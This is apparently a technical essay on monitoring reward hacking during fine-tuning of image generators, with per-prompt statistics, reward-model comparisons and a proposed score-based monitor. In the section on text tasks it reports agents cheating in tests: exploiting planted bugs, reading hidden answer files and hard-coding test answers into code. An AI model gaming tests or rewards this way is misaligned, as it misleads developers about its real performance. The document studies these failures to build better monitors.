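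These experiments don't show that the scores became comparable across prompts. Best-of-n sampling picks among answers to one prompt, so the offset c(x) can't affect the result. The annotator was also a reward model. If it had learned from same-prompt pairs, its cross-prompt labels would have passed on its own arbitrary offsets. Human annotators would have to decide whether a mediocre portrait is better or worse than a good street scene, and they may interpret that question differently.

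Labels that are easy to give also tend to measure the gap between two answers less precisely. Sun and colleagues' bound on the error in an estimated score difference contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that one answer beats the other. The factor is 4 for an even match, 11 at p = 0.9 and 101 at p = 0.99. They conclude that annotators should compare answers that are fairly close in reward, but cross-prompt pairs tend to be further apart.

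Even a reward model with no arbitrary offsets would give different average scores to different prompts, because a generator draws some subjects better than others. Cross-prompt comparisons can make a score mean the same thing for every prompt, but the average reward would still depend on which prompts are in the batch.

### How far scores differ between image prompts

Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and scored them with ICT. Their box plots show that both the range of scores and the highest score vary from prompt to prompt, as do similar plots for HP. The highest score would vary somewhat by chance even if the prompts were equivalent, because the maximum of 50 draws is noisy.

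The paper gives exact figures for three prompts at training step 300, after reward hacking had begun, again with 50 images per prompt. The standard deviation between prompts in this table is calculated from the three prompts' means.

| Reward model | Mean, prompt 1 | Mean, prompt 2 | Mean, prompt 3 | Standard deviation between the three means | Standard deviation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
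| CLIP | 0.2205 | 0.1421 | 0.2956 | 0.077 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| ICT | 0.8676 | 0.8114 | 0.9095 | 0.049 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| HPS | 0.2449 | 0.2661 | 0.2749 | 0.015 | 0.007 to 0.01 |
| HP | 0.7800 | 0.7805 | 0.7805 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 to 0.0009 |

Images for the third prompt had twice the CLIP score of images for the second. CLIP and HPS scores varied about twice as much between prompts as between images of the same prompt. ICT scores varied less than that between prompts, and HP scores hardly varied between them at all. Ba and colleagues describe the statistics as "drastically different" across prompts, which is true of CLIP but not of the HP means. The lowest-scoring prompt also depends on the reward model. It was the second prompt with CLIP and ICT, and the first with HPS and HP.

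Offsets and prompt difficulty may not explain all of these differences. The first prompt seems to be the one that Ba and colleagues followed over time, and its mean CLIP score had already dropped from 0.288 at step 100. The three prompts' scores may have started closer together and then fallen by different amounts. Base-model scores on the same prompts would have settled this.

### Mixed prompts against the same prompt

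The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much these differences weaken a monitor, though Ba and colleagues did not make one. On the prompt they followed, the mean CLIP score fell by 0.0206 between steps 100 and 200, the interval in which their experts placed the onset. The estimate assumes that the score fell by the same amount on every other prompt.

Suppose first that a monitor compares n prompts at step 100 with n different prompts at step 200. If the prompt means have a standard deviation of 0.077, the standard error of the difference between the two batches is

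0.077 × √(2/n)

Each batch needs about 110 prompts for the drop to reach two standard errors, assuming the monitor has the exact mean for each prompt. If it has only one image per prompt, the variation between images raises the number to about 145.

Now suppose that the monitor generates 50 images for one prompt at both steps. The differences between prompts drop out, and only the variation between images is left. With standard deviations of 0.0426 and 0.0416, the standard error is

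√(0.0426²/50 + 0.0416²/50) = 0.0084

The drop is then about 2.4 standard errors. Reaching 2.4 standard errors with one image for each of many changing prompts would take about 430 images in total instead of 100. By step 300 the score had fallen by 0.068, about 9 standard errors on the single prompt.

The 0.077 is the least reliable number here because it comes from three prompts. If the true standard deviation between prompts were 0.04, which is possible given only three prompts, about 30 prompts per batch would be enough instead of 110. Re-running the same prompts would then help less, but it would still help. The 50 images could also come from 50 fixed prompts, with one image each. This gives about the same standard error if all the prompts lose the same amount, because each prompt is still compared with itself.

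The mean, the standard deviation and the KL divergence are unstable across training steps because each step samples different prompts. Re-running a fixed set of prompts removes this instability. This corrects part of the conclusion of Ba and colleagues, who argue that these statistics are "fundamentally unstable" and can't support a detector.

Smoothing also removes much of the noise from differences between prompts. Ba and colleagues trained on 24 GPUs. If each GPU handled one prompt per step, the standard error of the difference between two steps would be 0.025, which is larger than the drop. Averaging over 50 consecutive steps would reduce it to under 0.004, making the drop clear, but dozens of steps late.

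Smoothing doesn't help if the mix of prompts drifts. If 10% of the batch changed from prompts like the second one in the table to prompts like the third, the average CLIP score would rise by 0.015, three quarters of the drop at onset, even if the generator didn't change. Such a drift could occur in a program that starts with easy prompts, or in one that skips prompts whose outputs all score alike.

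Even with a fixed prompt, the CLIP score isn't a reliable alarm at step 200. If the four reward models were independent, at least one would show a change of at least 2.4 standard errors by chance about 6% of the time. Repeating the test at every check would produce more false alarms.

A real change in scores also doesn't prove reward hacking, because healthy fine-tuning is supposed to change them too. Between steps 100 and 300, ICT rose by about 4 standard errors and HP by about 5 on the same prompt, while CLIP fell by 9. HP's rise was only 0.13% of its starting value, which no viewer is likely to notice. Standard errors can only help a monitor decide when to look at the images.

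### When most prompts improve and a few get worse

A fixed set of prompts can still mislead if the monitor averages over it. Take 100 prompts on which a held-out reward rises by 0.02 for 90 and falls by 0.10 for the other 10. The average change is

(90 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.10) / 100 = +0.008

This average is about 2.2 standard errors above zero, so it would pass a routine significance test for improvement. The share of prompts that improved, 90%, looks even better. The average change would be negative only if more than one prompt in six were damaged this badly.

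Ba and colleagues found that fine-tuning can raise a generator's average score even when its images beat the base model's in fewer than half of individual comparisons. On a standard set of prompts, training on HPS raised the average CLIP score from 0.337 to 0.350, but the fine-tuned generator's image had the higher CLIP score in only 37% of comparisons. All 15 of the fine-tuned generators they list had a higher average CLIP score than the base model, but only the one trained on CLIP alone won more than half of its comparisons.

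A few large gains can outweigh many small losses. If 37% of the images gained 0.069 and the rest lost 0.02, the average would rise by the reported amount. However, the same pattern appears in 14 out of 15 generators, which is suspicious, and the base model's average may come from different settings. If the figures are right, someone who read only the averages would miss a drop in text-image match on most of the images.

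### Does a single target for all prompts cause hacking?

Differences between prompts are central to how Ba and colleagues explain reward hacking itself. They write the usual loss for an image x as

L(x) = C − (w₁R₁(x) + w₂R₂(x) + …)

where the R are the scores from the reward models, the w are their weights, and C is a constant meant to be the highest total that any prompt can reach. They argue that some prompts have a lower limit than C. Training on those prompts aims for a total that no acceptable image can have, and so pushes the generator into hacking. They state this as a formal proposition.

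The argument fails for the loss as written. Training uses only the gradient of the loss, and the gradient of the constant C is zero, so setting C to 0, 1 or 1,000 gives the same updates. The loss has no target, and it favors a higher score on every prompt for as long as training continues. Even if all prompts had the same limit and C were equal to it, training would push scores past that limit just as strongly.

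Other losses would give C a real role. The push on a score R is how strongly the loss favours raising it, or −dL/dR.

| Loss for one score | Push on the score | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|
| C − R | 1, always | None |
| log C − log R | 1/R | None |
| max(0, C − R) | 1 below C, 0 above C | Training stops at C |
| (C − R)² | 2(C − R) | Training stops at C, and pushes harder the further away it is |

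Suppose that C is 0.30 in the squared loss, and that acceptable images can score up to 0.15 on one prompt and 0.35 on another. When the first prompt's score reaches 0.15, the push on it is still 2 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.30, and training keeps raising the score until it has doubled to 0.30. The second prompt's score also stops at 0.30, although acceptable images could reach 0.35. With this loss, a single target has the effect that Ba and colleagues describe. In policy-gradient training, subtracting C from every reward does not change the average update, and GRPO cancels C exactly.

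The proposition also depends on an invalid step. It assumes that when the total is above its limit, at least one score is above its own limit, as the definition of a reward-hacked image requires. Suppose a prompt has two acceptable images, with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The highest acceptable total is 1, and the limit for each reward model is also 1. An image with scores of (0.9, 0.9) has a total of 1.8, but neither score is above its limit. The only support given for the step is that the total "typically" exceeds its limit through lopsided increases, which is a guess about training and not a proof.

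Two baselines that Ba and colleagues trained gave results consistent with the algebra. Both used samples to estimate separate limits for each prompt. The first combined the limits into a weighted target, and if it used the loss above, they would cancel just as C does. Its images beat the base model's on HPS 82.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary equal-weight sum. The second used a squared loss for each reward model, where the limits do matter, and its images won 61.2% of the time. The squared loss apparently limited the gain on HPS, the reward model that the study's experts blamed for the hacking.

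However, with the squared loss, 6.7% of images scored below the base model's on all four reward models, compared with 3.2% for the equal-weight sum. This may be because a squared loss also penalizes a score for exceeding its estimated limit, even if the image is good and the estimate was too low.

Ba and colleagues are right that prompts have different amounts of room to improve. Suppose scores rise by 0.01 every 100 steps. A prompt with 0.02 of room reaches its limit after 200 steps, and one with 0.10 of room after 1,000. Any single stopping time is too late for the first or too early for the second. The problem with the ordinary loss is that it has no separate stopping point for each prompt, whatever the value of C.

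### Which text tasks attract the most hacking

How much an average hides depends on whether hacking is concentrated on a few prompts. Two tests of text models suggest that it is, but they are only indirect evidence about generators during fine-tuning. The models had finished training and worked as agents, taking a series of actions such as opening files or making moves. They were scored on winning a game or passing software tests instead of by a reward model.

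Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat in text games, including a file that contained the answer and a bug in the game's source code, so that a program could record every use of them. Five models played three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The researchers made the puzzles harder by cutting Wordle guesses from 6 to 2, raising the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from 3 to 7, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle with up to 50 moves instead of 5.

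For most models and puzzles, the share of games with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only 10 games, so a single rate can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than any one rate. Telling the models to play fair and avoid hacks lowered the rate, but not to zero. Threatening to replace them if they lost made little difference.

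The hack rate also depends on how easy the hack is to find. In Wordle, Roth and colleagues hid the answer file in six increasingly difficult ways, and models used it less as it became harder to reach. Two models read the file every time when the instructions gave its location, and never otherwise. The rate also varied with the type of hack. Averaged over 12 models, hacking occurred in 34.8% of runs with planted bugs, but in only 3.8% of runs where models could edit an opponent's instructions. One model, GLM-5.1, read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but edited them in under 6%. A hack rate measured on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. Some of the recorded hacks may also not be attempts to cheat, since an agent can open a file while exploring.

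In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found a much sharper contrast in programming. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems and the files containing most of the tests. Nine problems were ambiguous because either the tests accepted only one of several correct answers or some tests contradicted the problem statement. The table shows how often each agent wrote answers to particular tests into its program, or read them from the test file, instead of solving the problem.

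| Agent | 145 unambiguous problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

There were 9 hacks in 27 attempts at ambiguous problems and 4 in 435 attempts at the others. The ambiguous problems are only 6% of the total but account for more than two thirds of the hacks. The overall rate of 2.8% hides this concentration and makes hacking look like a small, general problem.

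Some of this contrast comes from the problems themselves. Gabor and colleagues point out that a few of the ambiguous problems are almost impossible to pass without hacking, so an honest agent would fail them. The way they found the ambiguous problems could also exaggerate the gap. GPT-5 flagged seven of them, and the researchers added the other two while reviewing what the agents had done. Reviewers are more likely to notice a problem if an agent hacked it. In the worst case, where all three agents hacked both of the added problems, moving those two to the other group would leave rates of 14% and 2.3%, a smaller but still large gap.

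Gabor and colleagues also found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less than its older ones on these problems. They caution that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks that their test doesn't include. Similarly, when the average rate of hacking on a fixed set of prompts falls during training, the hacking may have moved to prompts outside that set.

An honest attempt at a hard or ambiguous task is unlikely to earn the reward. If this carries over to images, the prompts most at risk of hacking would be those that the generator can't yet draw well, or those for which acceptable images score low. Ba and colleagues don't report how often hacking occurred on each prompt, so their results can't confirm this. A fixed set of prompts picked at random may include very few risky ones. If 6% of prompts are risky, a random set of 20 has a 29% chance of containing none.

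## Differences between reward models and which ones to compare

A monitor can score the same outputs with several reward models and check whether the scores diverge. If the training reward rises on a fixed set of prompts while other scores fall, the generator may be exploiting an error that the other reward models don't share. Ba and colleagues likewise argue that other reward models can give a hacked image lower scores.

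This check can miss hacking if the other reward models have the same error, because all the scores then rise together. It can also raise a false alarm if the other models measure something else, because their scores can fall when the generator trades a little of one quality for more of another, which may be what the developers want.

Diverging scores also don't show which reward model is at fault. In the run where experts blamed HPS, the HPS score fell on the test prompt and the ICT score rose the most. Someone who blamed the reward model with the largest rise would have removed ICT instead of HPS.

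### Trade-offs that look like hacking

Ba and colleagues also trained a generator on CLIP alone and recorded how all four scores changed from the base model's.

| Reward model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

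Both prompt-matching scores rose, and both human-preference scores fell. This is reward hacking by the basic check, but Ba and colleagues present it as a conflict between rewards, in which a generator close to its best can raise one score only by lowering another. They don't report what people thought of these images, so we can't tell from the table which interpretation is right.

The changes in the two scores were more uneven than the percentages imply. If the spreads that Ba and colleagues measured on their test prompt at step 100 also apply here, the CLIP score had risen by about half a standard deviation by step 400, while the HP score had fallen by about 30 standard deviations. HP scores normally vary so little that a 4% fall suggests some images had changed drastically, which looks more like damage than a mild trade-off.

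The pattern may not be general, though. On a standard set of prompts, training on CLIP alone raised the average HPS score by 2% and slightly lowered ICT, the opposite of the changes in the table. Those results come from the run's best checkpoint, which may have been saved before the damage occurred. The table's base scores are also close to those of the single test prompt, so the table may cover only one prompt or a few.

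There is better evidence that a falling score can be harmless. The generator that Ba and colleagues trained with their own method beat the base model on CLIP in only 43.6% of comparisons, yet human annotators preferred its images to the base model's 76% of the time. The two tests used different prompts, but an alarm based on CLIP would probably have stopped a run whose images people preferred.

### Are less accurate reward models easier to hack?

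Ba and colleagues measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which of two images was better. CLIP agreed 60.30% of the time, HPS 72.88%, ICT 87.58% and HP 88.47%. They call CLIP and HPS weak and ICT and HP strong, and propose that generators hack weak rewards more easily. They state this as an assumption in the appendix, but say in the main text that their experiments confirm it.

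The idea is plausible because a less accurate reward model has more errors to exploit. But this kind of accuracy depends on the images in the test, and fine-tuning can push a generator towards images that the test doesn't contain. A reward model could be right about 90% of ordinary pairs and still greatly overrate an unusual kind of image.

Their own results are mixed. During training with all four rewards, a vision-language model that checked the images removed the HPS reward at step 200 and the CLIP reward at step 600, though CLIP is less accurate. When they trained on one reward at a time, the share of images that scored below the base model's on all four rewards was 10.2% for ICT, 9.1% for CLIP, 4.1% for HP and 3.1% for HPS. By that measure, ICT, a strong reward, did the most damage, and HPS, a weak one, did the least. However, these figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they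 don't show which run would have collapsed first.

The accuracy ranking needs an independent test. Pick-High, one of the two datasets used to measure accuracy, comes from the same earlier paper as the group's models, ICT and HP. If the group developed these models on similar images, testing on Pick-High would favour them.

### Collapse signatures

A reward model can also leave recognisable damage, called a collapse signature. Ba and colleagues collected images from collapsed runs and used a vision-language model to summarise the images' flaws.

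| Reward model | Typical damage |
|---|---|
| CLIP | Pixelated texture and lost detail, which make the image look blurred |
| ICT | Overly smooth transitions and a loss of depth, the mildest of the four |
| HPS | Severe over-saturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes |
| HP | Pronounced artifacts along edges and over-saturated colour transitions |

They report that each reward model produces similar damage under different training methods. Their evidence is a set of representative images that human experts labelled. They don't report how often an expert could name the reward model from an unlabelled image. HPS and HP might be hard to tell apart this way, because both over-saturate colours.

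The over-saturation from HPS has the most support. Hong and colleagues found it when they trained Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues found it in FLUX.1-dev. It has now appeared in three generators, under both policy-gradient training and backpropagation. Only Ba and colleagues report the vertical stripes.

### Preference rewards and text-match rewards

Hong and colleagues compared HPS with two rewards for matching the prompt. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks for the requested objects. ORM, a language model that accepts images, has been fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. They trained Janus-Pro on each reward alone for about 3,000 steps, and on HPS and Grounding DINO together, while tracking eight scores.

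Training on either text-match reward lowered the scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. The pictures became simpler, less varied and less realistic, and they centred on the requested objects. Training on HPS had the opposite effect, and that run's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.

A held-out reward that works for one generator may not work for another. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another text-match score) showed no consistent upward trend in any of these runs. But PickScore and UnifiedReward both rose when Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS, even as its images became over-saturated.

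Ba and colleagues list signatures that concern colour, texture, edges and depth, but they don't list the duplicated limbs and distorted objects found in every run. This may be because they used DRaFT-K, which mostly affects detail.

### Visible faults that reward models miss

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out whether reward models penalise such faults. Both images in each pair had the same prompt, but only one contained visible artifacts. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half a correct answer.

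| Reward model | Built on | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-text model | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | Language model that accepts images | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | Language model that accepts images | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
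| DeQA | Language model that accepts images | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | Small network that uses CLIP features | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | Image-quality network | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

With 202 pairs, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. HPS and DeQA were therefore no better than guessing, while Aesthetic Score and MANIQA scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the clean image scored 0.227 on HPS and the flawed one 0.290. ORM also scored the flawed image higher, and Grounding DINO gave both the same score.

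Reward models can have similar accuracies for different reasons. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs. In the rest, it scored the clean image higher 78% of the time. A detector that only checks whether a racket is present need not give a warped one a lower score. HPS always scored the two images differently, but the difference was nearly useless for finding artifacts.

These results help explain why comparing reward models can fail to detect reward hacking. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, Aesthetic Score rose too. Both depend on CLIP, and neither reliably penalises artifacts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the images are good.

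Training on the HPS and Grounding DINO rewards together gave steadier, more moderate gains than training on either alone, but the pictures were still over-saturated and contained artifacts. Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward, a separate detector for such faults.

The WISE benchmark gives combined rewards more credit. These are its scores for the larger Janus-Pro model, which has 7 billion parameters.

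| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |

Training on either reward alone reduced realism, but training on both raised it above the base model's. Training on HPS alone also lowered the larger model's total WISE score, although it had raised the smaller model's. If WISE measures true quality, HPS training harmed the larger generator and improved the smaller one. Evidence that a reward model is safe for one generator may therefore not apply even to a larger version of that generator.

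### Sharp rewards

Scores can also diverge because of changes to an image that no viewer would notice. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image cause a classifier to mislabel it. They call a reward model sharp around an image x if a small change to the image can greatly lower its score r:

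sharpness = average over images of [r(x) − lowest score within distance ρ of x]

Taking one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest gives an estimate of the lowest score. For a small ρ, the score drops by roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. Backpropagation follows the same gradient toward higher scores, so it may find tiny changes that raise the training reward without improving the picture. A different reward model may not respond to those changes.

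Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS using DRaFT-K. During training, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. PickScore and ImageReward are themselves reward models, so these correlations are not direct evidence of the link between sharpness and human preference that Kim and Sim present. They also don't show that sharpness caused the low scores, since any two quantities that drift in opposite directions during a run will be negatively correlated.

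A stronger test is to change the sharpness and measure the effect. RSA-FT trains the generator on an estimate of the lowest reward near each image, and also makes small unfavourable changes to the generator's weights when computing the update. The results below are for DrawBench, a standard set of prompts.

| Generator | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
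| After DRaFT | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| After DRaFT with RSA-FT | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |

After ordinary DRaFT training, PickScore fell slightly and ImageReward rose, so whether this looks like hacking depends on which held-out reward is used. On a second set of prompts, both rose. Kim and Sim describe the DRaFT result as mild reward hacking in which the other rewards fell, but their ImageReward scores rose.

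RSA-FT raised all three scores, including the training reward, so it may reduce hacking or just train the generator more effectively. A study with 17 human evaluators favoured the method, but Kim and Sim say the study was too small to be conclusive.

A monitor could track sharpness without a second reward model, but Kim and Sim didn't test whether sharpness can detect reward hacking. Doubling every reward score also doubles the sharpness, so it would make more sense to compare a reward model's sharpness with its value at the start of training than with another model's.

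### The same answers under stronger judges

Text experiments offer a cleaner comparison between a training reward and a better one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. A language model called the training verifier marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

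The training used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test questions. The panel and the training verifier graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in their scores had to come from the grading.

Each check covers the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

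| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Some of the gains with the weak verifier were real. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. The score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. That drop is 19% of the gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues give 25%. With the strong verifier, the score was 0.316 at step 450.

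The falling scores are better evidence of harm than the exploitation rate. Once a generator stops improving, a larger share of the criteria marked as newly met will be grading mistakes that vary between checks, so the rate can rise even if the answers aren't getting worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the panel judged that a verifier had wrongly credited a criterion. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

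This supports Ba and colleagues' assumption that weaker rewards are easier to hack, at least for text. It also shows why a stronger judge isn't fully independent, since it can make the same kinds of mistakes, only less often. The panel may make them too. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, no better than GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. So a modest gap between judges on ordinary answers accompanied a much larger gap in how much they were exploited during training.

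Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that can be computed without a judge. They put the rubric in the generator's instructions, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the generator learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, so it could help decide when to stop training. But each configuration had only one run, and using the signal still means assuming that the rubric describes quality well.

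### The same judges without the rubric

That last assumption can fail even when the grading is accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model with the generator trained on medical questions under the strong verifier. The three panel models chose the trained generator's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but chose the base model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

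The judges without the rubric scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics favored such answers because 90.2% of their weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content.

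The judges' instructions probably account for some of the reversal. When scoring without the rubric, the models were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the base model. Still, the same three models judged in both cases, so replacing the training verifier with a different model would not have exposed the problem. To be useful, a held-out judge may need different criteria as well as a different model.

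### What averaging reward models can fix

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive when training on one reward should raise or lower another. Let r be the training reward, r′ the held-out reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. For a single prompt,

change in average r′ = Cov(r′, exp(r/β) / average of exp(r/β))

The covariance and the average are both over the base model's outputs. The second term is how many times more common an output becomes after training. The held-out reward therefore rises if outputs that become more common tend to have high held-out scores, and falls if they tend to have low ones.

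Suppose the base model produces three outputs equally often. Their training rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their held-out rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The average held-out reward starts at 0.267 and rises to 0.280 when β is 1. With stronger optimisation, at a β of 0.5, it falls to 0.244 because the generator produces the third output 87% of the time. The held-out reward can therefore improve under gentle optimisation and get worse under stronger optimisation, even if neither reward model changes.

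Developers could use the formula before training to estimate how far a held-out reward should fall through an ordinary trade-off. A fall larger than the estimate would deserve more attention. But the formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. The estimate also can't include an exploit absent from the base samples. The formula doesn't directly apply to the basic loss of Ba and colleagues, which has no KL penalty.

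In the same paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the covariance result to justify reward ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models. Under assumptions they call mild, the result of training on an average of n models approaches the result of training on the true reward at a rate of 1/√n. Halving the gap would thus take about four times as many models.

An average can only remove errors that cancel out. If every model's error has the same standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation c, the standard deviation of the average error is

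σ × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

Averaging four reward models halves the error if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 79% of the error remains, and adding more models can't reduce it below 71%. If all the models overrate saturated colours by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that bias. Adding CLIP to HPS is different from this kind of averaging, because they measure different qualities and aren't two noisy estimates of the same one.

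### Choosing held-out rewards

A good held-out reward should differ from the training reward in both training data and architecture. For a generator trained on HPS, PickScore is a weak choice because both are versions of CLIP tuned on human preferences. ImageReward is more useful because it is built on BLIP and did better on the artifact pairs. It still isn't sufficient, since its score rose when Wang and colleagues trained on HPS, even though the images were over-saturated.

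It helps to include one held-out reward that is meant to measure the same quality as the training reward. If HPS rises while a text-match score falls, the generator may have made an acceptable trade-off. That explanation is less convincing if ImageReward falls instead, because HPS and ImageReward are both supposed to predict human preference, so at least one must be wrong. A text-match score is still worth tracking, because training on HPS made text match worse in experiments by Hong and colleagues.

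Before training starts, developers should test each candidate reward model on known failures. For HPS, the test pairs should include over-saturated images and distorted objects, each matched with a good image for the same prompt. For text, they should include padded answers and answers that only partly meet a requirement. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so a reward model that is right 60% of the time can't be distinguished from guessing. Developers should count ties separately, because a reward model that gives both outputs the same score won't change its score when the failure appears.

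The chosen rewards also have to stay out of the training objective. Ba and colleagues began their main run by training on all four of their reward models, so none of the four could serve as a held-out check. Repeatedly using a held-out reward to select checkpoints also makes it a weaker check, because the selection favours checkpoints that benefit from its errors.

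## Building a per-prompt monitor from scores

Once developers have chosen their held-out rewards, they can run a monitor alongside training that uses only scores. It has six steps:

1. Choose probe prompts that cover different types and levels of difficulty.
2. Generate a sample of outputs for each prompt with the frozen base model.
3. Score every output with the training reward and the held-out rewards, and store its scores together as a vector.
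4. At fixed intervals, generate new outputs for the same prompts with the current generator and score them in the same way.
5. Compare the new scores with the base scores within each prompt.
6. Combine the results across prompts.

The last two steps have to come in that order because averaging first would let many small gains hide a few large losses. Ba and colleagues similarly sample the base model and store score vectors, but they use the vectors as training targets rather than as an alarm. The false-alarm rates in this section are calculated and have not been measured on a real training run.

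### Choosing prompts and sampling the base model

The types should cover what users ask for and what the reward models might misjudge, such as portraits, street scenes, counted objects, written words and abstract styles. To measure difficulty, someone can count the acceptable images among ten base images for each candidate prompt. A prompt with eight or more could count as easy, and one with three or fewer as hard. Five prompts for each combination of the five types and two difficulty levels make 50 prompts.

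This selects more hard prompts than a random draw would, and results from text agents suggest that hacking may be most common on those. An average over these 50 prompts no longer estimates the average over users' prompts, but that matters little to someone looking for damage on individual prompts.

Hacking can also move to prompts outside the set. The base model is frozen, so at any check developers can sample both it and the fine-tuned model on a few new prompts. These prompts have no scores from earlier checks, but developers can still use them to compare the two models.

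The sampling settings have to stay the same throughout a run. Ba and colleagues used a guidance weight of zero and 512 by 512 pixel images. Changing the guidance weight halfway through might shift every score, which would look like an effect of training.

The monitor adds little to training time. Ba and colleagues generated 50 base images per prompt in two hours, about 12% of the training time. If they did this for all 5,000 training prompts, they made 250,000 images. At that rate, generating the 2,500 base images for a 50-prompt monitor would take a little over a minute on the same hardware. Generating 20 new images per prompt at each check would take about half a minute, while 100 training steps took about ten minutes.

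### Bounds, dominance and the Pareto frontier

For a single reward model, the estimated per-prompt reward bound is the highest score among the M = 50 base images. With several reward models, the image that scores highest on one rarely scores highest on the others, so Ba and colleagues also compare the images' full score vectors. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward model and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of images that no other image dominates.

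Take five invented base images for one prompt, scored by ICT and HP.

| Image | ICT | HP | Images that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.780 | None |
| B | 0.85 | 0.778 | None |
| C | 0.78 | 0.779 | A |
| D | 0.90 | 0.775 | None |
| E | 0.84 | 0.776 | B |

Images A, B and D form the frontier. The ICT bound is 0.90, from image D, and the HP bound is 0.780, from image A. No image reaches both bounds.

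Suppose the fine-tuned generator produces an image with scores of 0.89 and 0.779. Each score is below its bound, but the image dominates B and none of the five images dominates it. The frontier therefore detects unusual combinations of scores that the separate bounds miss.

Unfortunately, the frontier gets looser with every reward model. If the scores are independent, the expected number of undominated images among n follows from a result in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009). Write m(d, n) for that number with d reward models. Then m(1, n) = 1, and

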